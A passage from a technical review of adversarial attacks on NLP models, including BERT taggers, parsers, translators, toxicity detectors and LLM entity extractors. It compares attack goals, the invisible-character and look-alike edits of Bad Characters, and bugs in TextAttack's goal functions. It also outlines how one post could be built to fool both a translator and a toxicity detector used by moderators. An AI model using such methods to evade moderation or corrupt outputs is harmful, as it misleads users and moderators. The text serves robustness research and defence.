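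Simoncini and Spanakis used the strict goal to attack a BERT tagger on 256 CoNLL-2003 sentences that the tagger had labeled almost perfectly. Each attack could use up to 120 seconds and 512 queries per sentence. DeepWordBug makes typos, BERT-ATTACK replaces words, and CLARE replaces and inserts words. In the table, the share of entities wrong covers only successful attacks, while precision and recall cover the whole sample. Before the attacks, precision was 98% and recall was 99%.

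| Attack | May edit names | Success | Entities wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 character edits | yes | 78% | 64% | 48% | 49% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 character edits | no | 27% | 24% | 86% | 92% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 30 character edits | no | 30% | 23% | 82% | 93% |
| BERT-ATTACK | no | 44% | 20% | 72% | 88% |
| CLARE | no | 37% | 56% | 78% | 81% |

(The paper labels the precision column "accuracy", but its F1 scores are the harmonic mean of that column and recall, so the column must be precision.)

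BERT-ATTACK fooled the tagger on more sentences than CLARE, but CLARE did far more damage on the sentences where it succeeded. Both attacks left the tagger's F1 score at 79%. One successful edit changed "standings" to "ranking", which made the tagger miss "Super G", the name of a skiing event.

The goal doesn't count entities that the tagger invents. Simoncini and Spanakis explain this by saying that the CoNLL-2003 metrics consider only real entities, which is wrong because false alarms lower precision and therefore F1. Their own results suggest that the omission matters. Under BERT-ATTACK, for every 100 real entities, the tagger missed 12 and reported about 34 that were wrong. Some of the 34 must be fragments of missed names, like "Maria" without "Lopez", but 12 misses can hardly account for all of them, so much of the attack's damage was in errors that its score didn't measure.

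The one-error test can also hide an improvement in the victim model. The researchers trained the same kind of BERT tagger on a third of the CoNLL-2003 training data, with and without 500 added adversarial sentences. They then attacked both versions with DeepWordBug, this time with the ordinary goal. F1 under attack was 72% with the extra sentences and 51% without them, while the attack's success rate was 84% with them and 89% without.

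### Attacking the words around a name

DeepWordBug did best when it could edit names, but those edits are the hardest to judge. A reader can still recognise "Siemnes" as a company, but an unfamiliar surname with five changed characters may no longer look like a name. Many attacks therefore edit only the other words.

Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, asked which of those words matter most. In a sentence about Wilson rackets, for example, "rackets" is a better clue that "Wilson" is a company than "tournament" is. They compared five ways of choosing words to edit:

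- at random;
- by part of speech, taking nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs;
- by grammatical links to a name;
- by closeness to a name within a noun phrase;
- by gradients, which estimate how strongly a word interacts with a name in the model.

The attack replaced each chosen word with either a random WordNet synonym or a word predicted by RoBERTa. The victim model was a BERT tagger, tested on three datasets. Replacing five words per sentence with synonyms lowered F1 by 10% to 20%. RoBERTa's words lowered it considerably more, but made the sentences slightly less similar to the originals.

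The attack made a fixed number of edits and used F1 only to measure the result, so the scores don't show what a search with F1 as its goal could achieve. They also give limited support to the idea of targeting informative words. Choosing words at random was among the most effective methods, as was choosing them by gradient, but random choices kept less of the original meaning. All methods did less damage on W-NUT17, a set of short, noisy texts. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the model can't rely much on context in those texts even before the attack.

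An edit can change a name's correct tag without changing the name itself. If "Wilson rackets" becomes "Wilson guidance", Wilson may well be a person. A tagger that switches its answer from organisation to person would then be right, but a goal that compares the new answer with the old tags would count it as an error.

### Keeping the tags in line

All of these goals compare new tags with old ones, which works only while the same position in both lists belongs to the same word. Adding "Yesterday" at the start of the example gives a sentence of five words, for which a perfect tagger returns O, B-PER, I-PER, O, B-ORG. The first four of these tags all differ from the original four when compared by position. The added "yes" had the same effect on the positional goal for translations. The problem is easier to fix for a tagger because an attack can record its edits and move each old tag with its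 word.

SeqAttack tags every inserted word O and, if the word splits a name, corrects the tags on either side. Inserting "and" into the example gives "Maria and Lopez joined Siemens", so "Lopez" changes from I-PER to B-PER. The rule gives the wrong tags when the new word becomes part of a name. Adding "University" to the end of "She moved to Boston" turns a place into an organisation, but the rule would still tag "Boston" as a place and "University" as O. SeqAttack rejects replacement words that are names themselves, but such a filter could easily let "university" through, because it is an ordinary noun on its own.

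Deletions and typos need similar care. If "Maria" is deleted from "Maria Lopez", the tag of "Lopez" has to change from I to B. Deleting a space can produce "joinedSiemens", one word with two old tags. A typo can change the number of word pieces even when the number of words stays the same, so a program that compares tags piece by piece would compare the wrong ones. Paraphrases are harder to handle because words can move anywhere. SeqAttack looks for the original names in a paraphrase, restores their tags and labels all other words O. It keeps only paraphrases that contain at least one of those names.

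Another option is to ignore positions and compare sets of entities, here {Maria Lopez: person, Siemens: organisation}. Adding "Yesterday" then doesn't change the set. This method works less well for names that occur twice and for edits that change the spelling of a name.

### When the correct answer changes with the edit

Part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, is more sensitive to edits than entity recognition, because almost any change to a sentence's grammar changes some correct tag. The same is true of dependency parsing, which links each word to its "head", the word it depends on grammatically. A parser is in effect a tagger whose labels are the other words of the sentence. Both tasks are forms of structured prediction, where the parts of the output depend on one another.

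*SHARP* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) measured how often edits change the correct answer. The researchers attacked a sentiment classifier and a dependency parser, replacing the same proportion of words, and asked people to label the edited texts. About 80% of the texts kept their original sentiment, but only about 20% kept their original parse. The comparison is rough because the two attacks used different methods.

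Stricter rules keep far more parses intact. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) allowed a replacement only if it had the same part of speech and BERT considered it likely in context. Human judges found that 75% to 80% of the edited sentences kept their structure. *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2021) added filters for grammar, fluency and similarity in meaning, which raised the share to 85%. Its attack had a 44% success rate against the same kind of parser, compared with 51% for the earlier attack. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the earlier successes were probably sentences whose correct parse had changed.

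Zheng and colleagues count any new parser error as a success, except in links that touch an edited word. The same exception would be useful for taggers, since an edited word's correct tag is the most likely to have changed. When their attack has access to the parser's scores, it lowers the same loss that Seq2Sick uses to change every word. Here, that loss is the sum of the margins by which the correct heads outscore their highest-scoring rivals.

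The loss doesn't quite match the success test, because it sums the leads of all the words, while the attack needs only one error to succeed. A four-word sentence with leads of 6, 6, 6 and 1 has a sum of 19, and one with four leads of 4 has a sum of 16. The search therefore picks the second, although the first is closer to an error. The smallest lead would be a better guide. Even so, the attack succeeded on 77% of sentences when it could change up to 15% of the words.

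A harder, targeted version changes up to three words in one phrase and succeeds only if the parser makes a mistake inside another phrase. An attack with access to the parser's internals worked on 40% of suitable sentences against the same parser, and on 29% when at least one word separated the two phrases.

### Other models as the reference

If the correct output may have changed, an attacker can estimate the new one. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, run two other models, *A* and *B*, on the edited sentence and treat their agreement as the correct answer. For a victim model *V*, their score is

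*f*(*A*, *B*) − *f*(*V*, *A*) − *f*(*V*, *B*).

The paper describes *f* as the difference between two outputs, but the signs in the formula make sense only if *f* is their similarity. Zhang and colleagues define *f* that way when they restate the formula. They also add 2, so the score is never negative.

If similarity is the share of words with the same tag, each word's contribution to Zhang and colleagues' score can be calculated separately. The score starts at 1. In a sentence of *n* words, each word adds 2/*n* if *A* and *B* agree and *V* differs, 1/*n* if all three disagree, and nothing if *V* matches *A* or *B*. For example, if *A* and *B* tag "Maria Lopez joined Siemens" correctly and *V* misses only the name "Maria Lopez", those two words each add 2/4 and the score is 2.

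The method needs no correct tags and no alignment with the original sentence, so the attack can rewrite the sentence freely. Han and colleagues trained a model to do the rewriting and also rewarded it for fluency and for keeping the meaning. In one example, it changed "Stocks kept falling" to "But stocks went falling", and the victim model tagged "But" as a proper noun.

The estimate fails when *A* and *B* make the same mistake. In tests on part-of-speech tagging, Han and colleagues excluded sentences on which the two reference taggers disagreed. They counted each remaining sentence as a success if the victim model tagged any word differently from the reference taggers. By this measure, 89.0% of the rewritten sentences were successes, but so were 45.7% of the original ones. When people checked 50 of the rewritten sentences, they found a real tagging error in 52% of them. The error rate per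 word was 14.5% by the automatic measure and 8.1% by the human check.

The score is less useful when the reference models are too similar to the victim model. In the parsing experiments, Han and colleagues replaced *A* and *B* with two models of the same design as the victim model, trained from different random starting points. The share of words with a human-confirmed error fell from 18.3% to 11.4%.

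### Language models that return entities as text

Entity recognition is moving from taggers to language models that write out a list of entities. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) suggests that such models could gradually replace taggers. *Adversarial Robustness for Large Language NER models using Disentanglement and Word Attributions*, by Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, describes an early attack on these language models that edits important words inside and outside the names.

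If the model generates a list of entities instead of labelling each word, BLEU would be a poor goal because it is sensitive to order, and a model that lists "Siemens" before "Maria Lopez" has made no mistake. It makes more sense to convert the text to a set of entities and compare sets with F1. This avoids most alignment problems but loses the confidences that guide a search, unless the model also provides them. However, if an attacker changes "Lopez" to "Lopze" and the model returns the corrected name, an exact comparison with the edited text counts a sensible answer as an error.

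*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested taggers and language models on the same edited sentences. The edits were small, controlled changes, such as a new spelling or a switch to the passive, and were not produced by an attack. People relabelled each edited sentence, so the comparison doesn't assume that the old labels still hold. Instability is the average size of the change in a sentence's entity-level F1, up or down, on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over all 17 kinds of edit, it was 7.4 for a BERT tagger, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 and 6.7 for Claude 3.5. The two models trained to reason were less stable than the older tagger, with averages of 9.3 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for DeepSeek R1.

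Replacing names with ones from regions often underrepresented in training data had the largest effect, an average change of 25.8. But in most of these cases the models recognised the new names more easily. Otmakhova and colleagues deliberately count improvements too, because they want to know whether a model depends on the particular wording of a text. An attacker who used the same measure as a score would often get high scores for changes that improve the model's performance.

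Drops in F1 can also mislead when models start from different scores. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) added noise to Bangla text and tested models that detect mentions of events. BanglaBERT large lost 14.6 points of F1 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.7, but they scored almost the same on the noisy text because BanglaBERT fell from 68.9 to 54.3 and Llama from 57.6 to 54.9.

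## One attack run with goals for all three output types

Each attack described so far was built around one or two output types, so its results don't separate the effect of the goal from the effects of the edits and the search. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) kept the edits and search method the same and changed the goal across models for translation, toxicity detection, textual entailment (also called natural language inference), entity recognition and sentiment analysis.

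The researchers' edits change how a computer stores a text but barely change how it looks on screen. The attacker adds invisible characters, swaps letters for look-alikes, or inserts control characters that reorder or delete other characters when the text is displayed. Because the reader still sees the original text, the correct translation, label or set of entities stays the same. With word substitutions, by contrast, a translator's or tagger's changed output may be correct. The attack therefore needs no constraint on meaning, only a limit on the number of edits, which the researchers varied from zero to five.

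The search method, differential evolution, starts with a population of random edits. It repeatedly combines them to make new edits and replaces an old edit when a new one scores at least as well. Boucher and colleagues used a population of 32 and at most ten rounds.

### The objectives

The paper's algorithm has three objectives:

- untargeted: maximise the edit distance between the attacked output and the clean output;
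- targeted: minimise the edit distance between the attacked output and a chosen output;
- slow-down: maximise the time the model takes to answer.

As printed, the algorithm always keeps the candidate with the larger value, and the targeted objective has no minus sign, so the search would move away from its target. Boucher's thesis (2024), *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, covers the same experiments and contains the same version. The targeted attacks worked, so the mistake is probably only in the printed algorithm.

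Edit distance makes sense for translations but not for classes, because it would only compare the spelling of their names. For emotion labels, changing "joy" to "anger" would score 5 and changing it to "fear" would score 4. For toxicity detection and targeted entailment, Boucher and colleagues based the search on the model's class probabilities instead, and their introduction mentions a separate loss function for each task. The same edits and search thus worked across output types, but the score had to change.

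### Results on five tasks

The table gives the results with up to five edits per text. For the targeted attacks, the researchers tried every possible label as the target for each text.

| Task and goal | Texts | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, untargeted | 500 | BLEU against a human translation | near zero |
| Translation, slow-down | 500 | running time | at least doubled |
| Toxicity, untargeted | 250 | toxic comments detected | down by up to 75% |
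| Entailment, untargeted | 500 | accuracy | near zero |
| Entailment, targeted | 100 | target label predicted | up to 80.0% |
| Entities, targeted | 500 | at least one token with the target label | up to 90.2% |
| Emotions, targeted | 500 | target label predicted | up to 79.2% |

The paper describes its untargeted results as "near zero," including those for toxicity detection, where the more exact figure of 75% doesn't support that description.

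"Up to" refers to the most effective kind of edit. Invisible characters had no effect on the tagger, the emotion classifier or IBM's toxicity detector, probably because their tokenizers discard them. But they worked on the entailment model, which is also a classifier, so the difference seems to come from how each model processes text rather than from its output type.

The average time needed to find one adversarial example also varied by task, from 18 seconds for toxicity detection to 51 for untargeted entailment and 432 for translation. The researchers cut the test to 20 sentences and three rounds of search for Google's and Microsoft's commercial translators, which charge for use.

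The model's translation of the English sentence "And I think about my father" illustrates what the BLEU scores mean. Without invisible characters, the output matches the human translation exactly, for a BLEU of 100. One invisible character in the input lowers BLEU to 19.3. With three, the model returns a mostly fluent sentence about not confusing one person's soul with another's, and with four it repeats the word "parent" many times. Both outputs have a BLEU of 1.9. With five, it writes "Et" dozens of times, and BLEU falls to 0.9.

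Edit distance, which guided the search, has no upper limit and grows with every repeated word. It therefore gives a higher score to runaway repetition, which any user would notice, than to a fluent sentence with a wrong fact. In another of the paper's examples, the reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the digits are stored in reverse order, so the French translation says account 4321. This may be the most harmful output in the paper, but its edit distance from the correct translation is only 4.

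### How much the score helped

Boucher and colleagues repeated the targeted entailment attack using only the predicted label. The best success rate was 79.6%, compared with 80.0% when the search used the class probabilities. The gap was slightly larger with fewer edits.

A hard-label search is little better than trying edits at random until it succeeds, so the small gap suggests that random edits were nearly enough. Boucher's thesis supports this. When he made examples by hand, the first or second random edit usually achieved the goal, particularly against models with few possible outputs, such as classifiers. Even if a random edit worked only one time in ten, a starting population of 32 would include at least one success for 97% of texts.

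The experiments are therefore good evidence that one attack can work with different goals, but weaker evidence that those goals guided the search. A comparison with random edits, like the one Tan and colleagues made for Morpheus, would show how much each score contributed.

### Slowing a model down

In the paper's definition, an attack meets the slow-down goal if the model takes longer on the edited text than on the original. This goal depends only on running time, which can be measured for any model, so it can use the same formula for class probabilities, generated text and word labels.

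The possible slowdown still depends on the output type. A classifier or tagger usually processes a text once, so its running time depends mainly on the length of the input. A generator runs again for every token it writes, so an edit that makes it repeat itself can multiply its running time. Boucher and colleagues tested the slowdown goal on the translation model, where reordering characters had the largest effect. An earlier attack by Shumailov and colleagues slowed a translator more by putting Chinese characters into Russian text, but a reader would notice that edit.

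The paper's success test is too easy to pass. Two runs on the same text rarely take exactly the same time, so an edit with no effect would pass in about half of cases. Averaging over several runs and requiring the time to double would give a more meaningful result.

TextAttack's version of the attack has no slow-down goal. The library's goal functions receive the model's output, not its running time, so a user would have to write a wrapper that returns the time and a goal function that scores it. The user would also have to turn off the cache of past outputs, which would otherwise return the old time for a repeated text.

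### TextAttack's seven goals

The latest release of the library by Morris and colleagues, version 0.3.11 of 14 August 2026, includes the attack under the name bad-characters. The user chooses one of seven goals and one of the four kinds of edit. The attack has no constraints. By default it makes only one edit per text, so reproducing the paper's strongest results requires raising that limit to five.

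| Goal | Output the wrapper must return | Range of the score | Success by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted classification | class scores | 0 to 1 | target class leads, or is the correct class |
| Strict targeted | class scores | 0 to 1 | target class leads |
| Targeted with bonus | class scores | 0 to 2 | target class leads |
| Logit sum | logits | no limits | first logit is below 0.5 |
| BLEU | a string | 0 to 1 | BLEU is 0 |
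| Edit distance | a string | 0 or below | never |
| Entities | tags with confidences | 0 or above | at least one tag has the chosen type |

The list has no goal for ordinary untargeted classification, so it doesn't cover the paper's untargeted entailment attack. A user could approximate that attack by targeting each wrong class in turn.

In the code for TextAttack's bad-characters, the attack relies on the wrapper returning the kind of output the goal expects. Some mismatches cause an error, such as returning a string when the goal expects class scores, but others don't. For example, if a wrapper returns softmax probabilities to the logit-sum goal, the attack runs, but every edit gets the same score.

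TextAttack's differential evolution search keeps the result with the highest score and never checks whether an edit has succeeded. With the plain and strict targeted goals, a failed edit can score higher than a successful one, so the search can find a successful edit and then discard it for a failed one. The bonus form prevents this.

The logit-sum goal has the same problem. Suppose one edit gives logits of 0.4 and 2, and another gives 1 and −3. Only the first edit succeeds, because its first logit is below 0.5. But the second edit has the lower sum, so the search returns it and reports a failure.

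### Two goals with misleading signs

Differential evolution raises the score, in line with TextAttack's API reference. It uses a routine from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, that finds the lowest value of a function, so TextAttack gives the routine the negative of the score.

The edit-distance goal, MaximizeLevenshtein, has the wrong sign for a search that maximizes the score, because the code in TextAttack's documentation returns minus the distance. An edit that changes 4 characters of the output scores −4 and one that changes 17 scores −17, so the search ranks the first higher. If the reference is the model's clean output, an edit that leaves the output unchanged would get the best possible score, 0. If the reference is a human translation, the search ranks edits higher if they bring the model's output closer to it, which could improve the translation.

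The success test is correct because it reverses the sign before comparing the distance with the user's target. But if the target is 20, the search can find an output at a distance of 25, discard it and report a failure. To fix the goal, a user would have to change the sign in both the score and the test. The documentation's copy of this code predates version 0.3.11, so anyone using that release would need to check the sign before changing it.

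The entity goal's code appears to be right and its description wrong. TextAttack's documentation describes the goal as "effectively suppressing" one type of entity, but the search raises the model's total confidence in that type, and the attack succeeds as soon as the total is above zero. This is close to the targeted goal in *Bad Characters*, which requires at least one token to have the chosen label.

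A user who follows the description and chooses "PER" to hide people's names will therefore get an attack that looks for more of them. The unedited sentence "Maria Lopez joined Siemens" already passes the success test, and the search can raise the score further just by splitting "Lopez" into more pieces. It could report success even though the tagger still finds the right name and nothing else.

### Comparing results across output types

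The scores have different units. A fall in a class probability can add at most 1 to a score, while an edit distance can reach the hundreds. Even two scores that run from 0 to 1 can mean different things. A targeted classification score of 0.9 means the model is confident in the attacker's class, but a 0.9 on the BLEU goal can come from a good paraphrase.

Success rates look easier to compare because they are all percentages, but they start from different levels. With three entailment labels, the model's clean prediction always matches exactly one of the three targets. One third of the attacks therefore succeed without any edits, regardless of the model's accuracy. With six emotions, the share is one sixth. If the attack keeps these successes, the rate among texts that didn't already meet the goal is

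(final rate − rate without edits) / (1 − rate without edits).

For entailment, this is (0.800 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 70%. For emotions, it is (0.792 − 0.167) / 0.833, or 75%, so the correction reverses the order of the two tasks.

The entity result of 90.2% also needs correcting for attacks that met their goal without edits, but their share depends on the sentences. For example, "Maria Lopez joined Siemens" contains a person and an organisation, so it already meets the goal for two of the tagger's four entity types. If half of all attacks had met their goal without edits, the corrected rate would be 80.4%. Boucher and colleagues chose this loose test because their edits change how the tagger splits words, which makes it hard to match new labels with old ones.

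TextAttack can skip texts that already meet the goal without edits, but this setting is off by default in bad-characters. Turning it on removes these successes, though results on different tasks would then cover different selections of texts. A report should therefore include the number of texts skipped and the success rate without edits.

The success tests also require different amounts of damage. One mislabeled token can be enough for an attack on a tagger to succeed, whereas an attack on a translation model reaches TextAttack's default BLEU target only if the translation loses every four-word match with its reference. The two thresholds are not calibrated to be equally severe, and changing either one would change the corresponding success rate.

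Even with matching thresholds, the paper's results couldn't show which output type is easiest to attack. Boucher and colleagues tested only one tagger, and every task had its own models, tokenizers and data. A fairer experiment would train a classifier, a tagger and a generator from the same base model and attack all three on the same texts.

Comparisons within one output type are safer but still need care. The researchers used TextAttack to run five older attacks on the entailment model and found that ten of their own edits worked about as well. All the attacks had the same goal, but the older ones had to follow various constraints on visible changes. For this reason, TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on two synonym attacks to better preserve meaning and grammar, the success rate fell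 by more than 70 percentage points.

### Fooling two kinds of model with one text

Some attackers need a single text to fool models with different output types. Boucher and colleagues describe a government that wants to spread incitement on a social network whose moderators don't speak the local language. The moderators might rely on a translator and a toxicity detector, so the same post would have to fool both.

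Adding the two scores would be a poor way to search for such a post because their scales differ. Lowering the probability of "toxic" from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 0.8, while changing one five-letter word in the translation can add 5. The search would favor edits that change the translation and might leave the detector working. A better goal function would require success on both models, rescale each score, and rank failed edits by whichever model is further from its threshold.

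The attacker could also make an example against one model and hope that it works on the other. Examples made against Google's translator also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa, but both services return the same type of output. Transfer to another output type seems plausible with these edits because they disrupt how a model processes words, before it produces any output. Transfer can also fail completely, since invisible characters degraded the translation model's output but had no effect on IBM's toxicity detector.

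Fact-checking systems offer related evidence because they combine two kinds of model. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) attacked a system that checks claims against Wikipedia in *Fact-Saboteurs*. A retrieval model ranks sentences by relevance and passes the top five to a classifier, which decides whether they support the claim, refute it or give too little information. Abdelnabi and Fritz disguised the relevant sentences using several methods, including the edits from *Bad Characters*. An edit chosen to mislead a classifier can also lower a sentence's rank, so the sentence may never reach the classifier. Such an edit transfers from a classifier to a ranking model, but a text generator might react differently.

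In his thesis, Boucher also tested search engines, which return a ranked list of pages. He measured disruption as the share of the original results that disappear when the query contains hidden edits. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* applies the same formula to sets of labels. The formula works for both because each output is a set of items that a program can match exactly.

In a separate test, he put hidden edits into copies of Wikipedia articles and searched for their ordinary titles. Google found 98% to 99% of the indexed articles when he used either of two invisible characters, but almost none with the other edits. Bing failed to match titles with articles containing those two characters. The two search engines return the same type of output, so the difference must come from how they process text.

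A defence that cleans the input could therefore protect models of all three output types. Boucher and colleagues tested one on the translation model. They turned each text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike letters. It also lowered BLEU on unedited text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread ordinary words.
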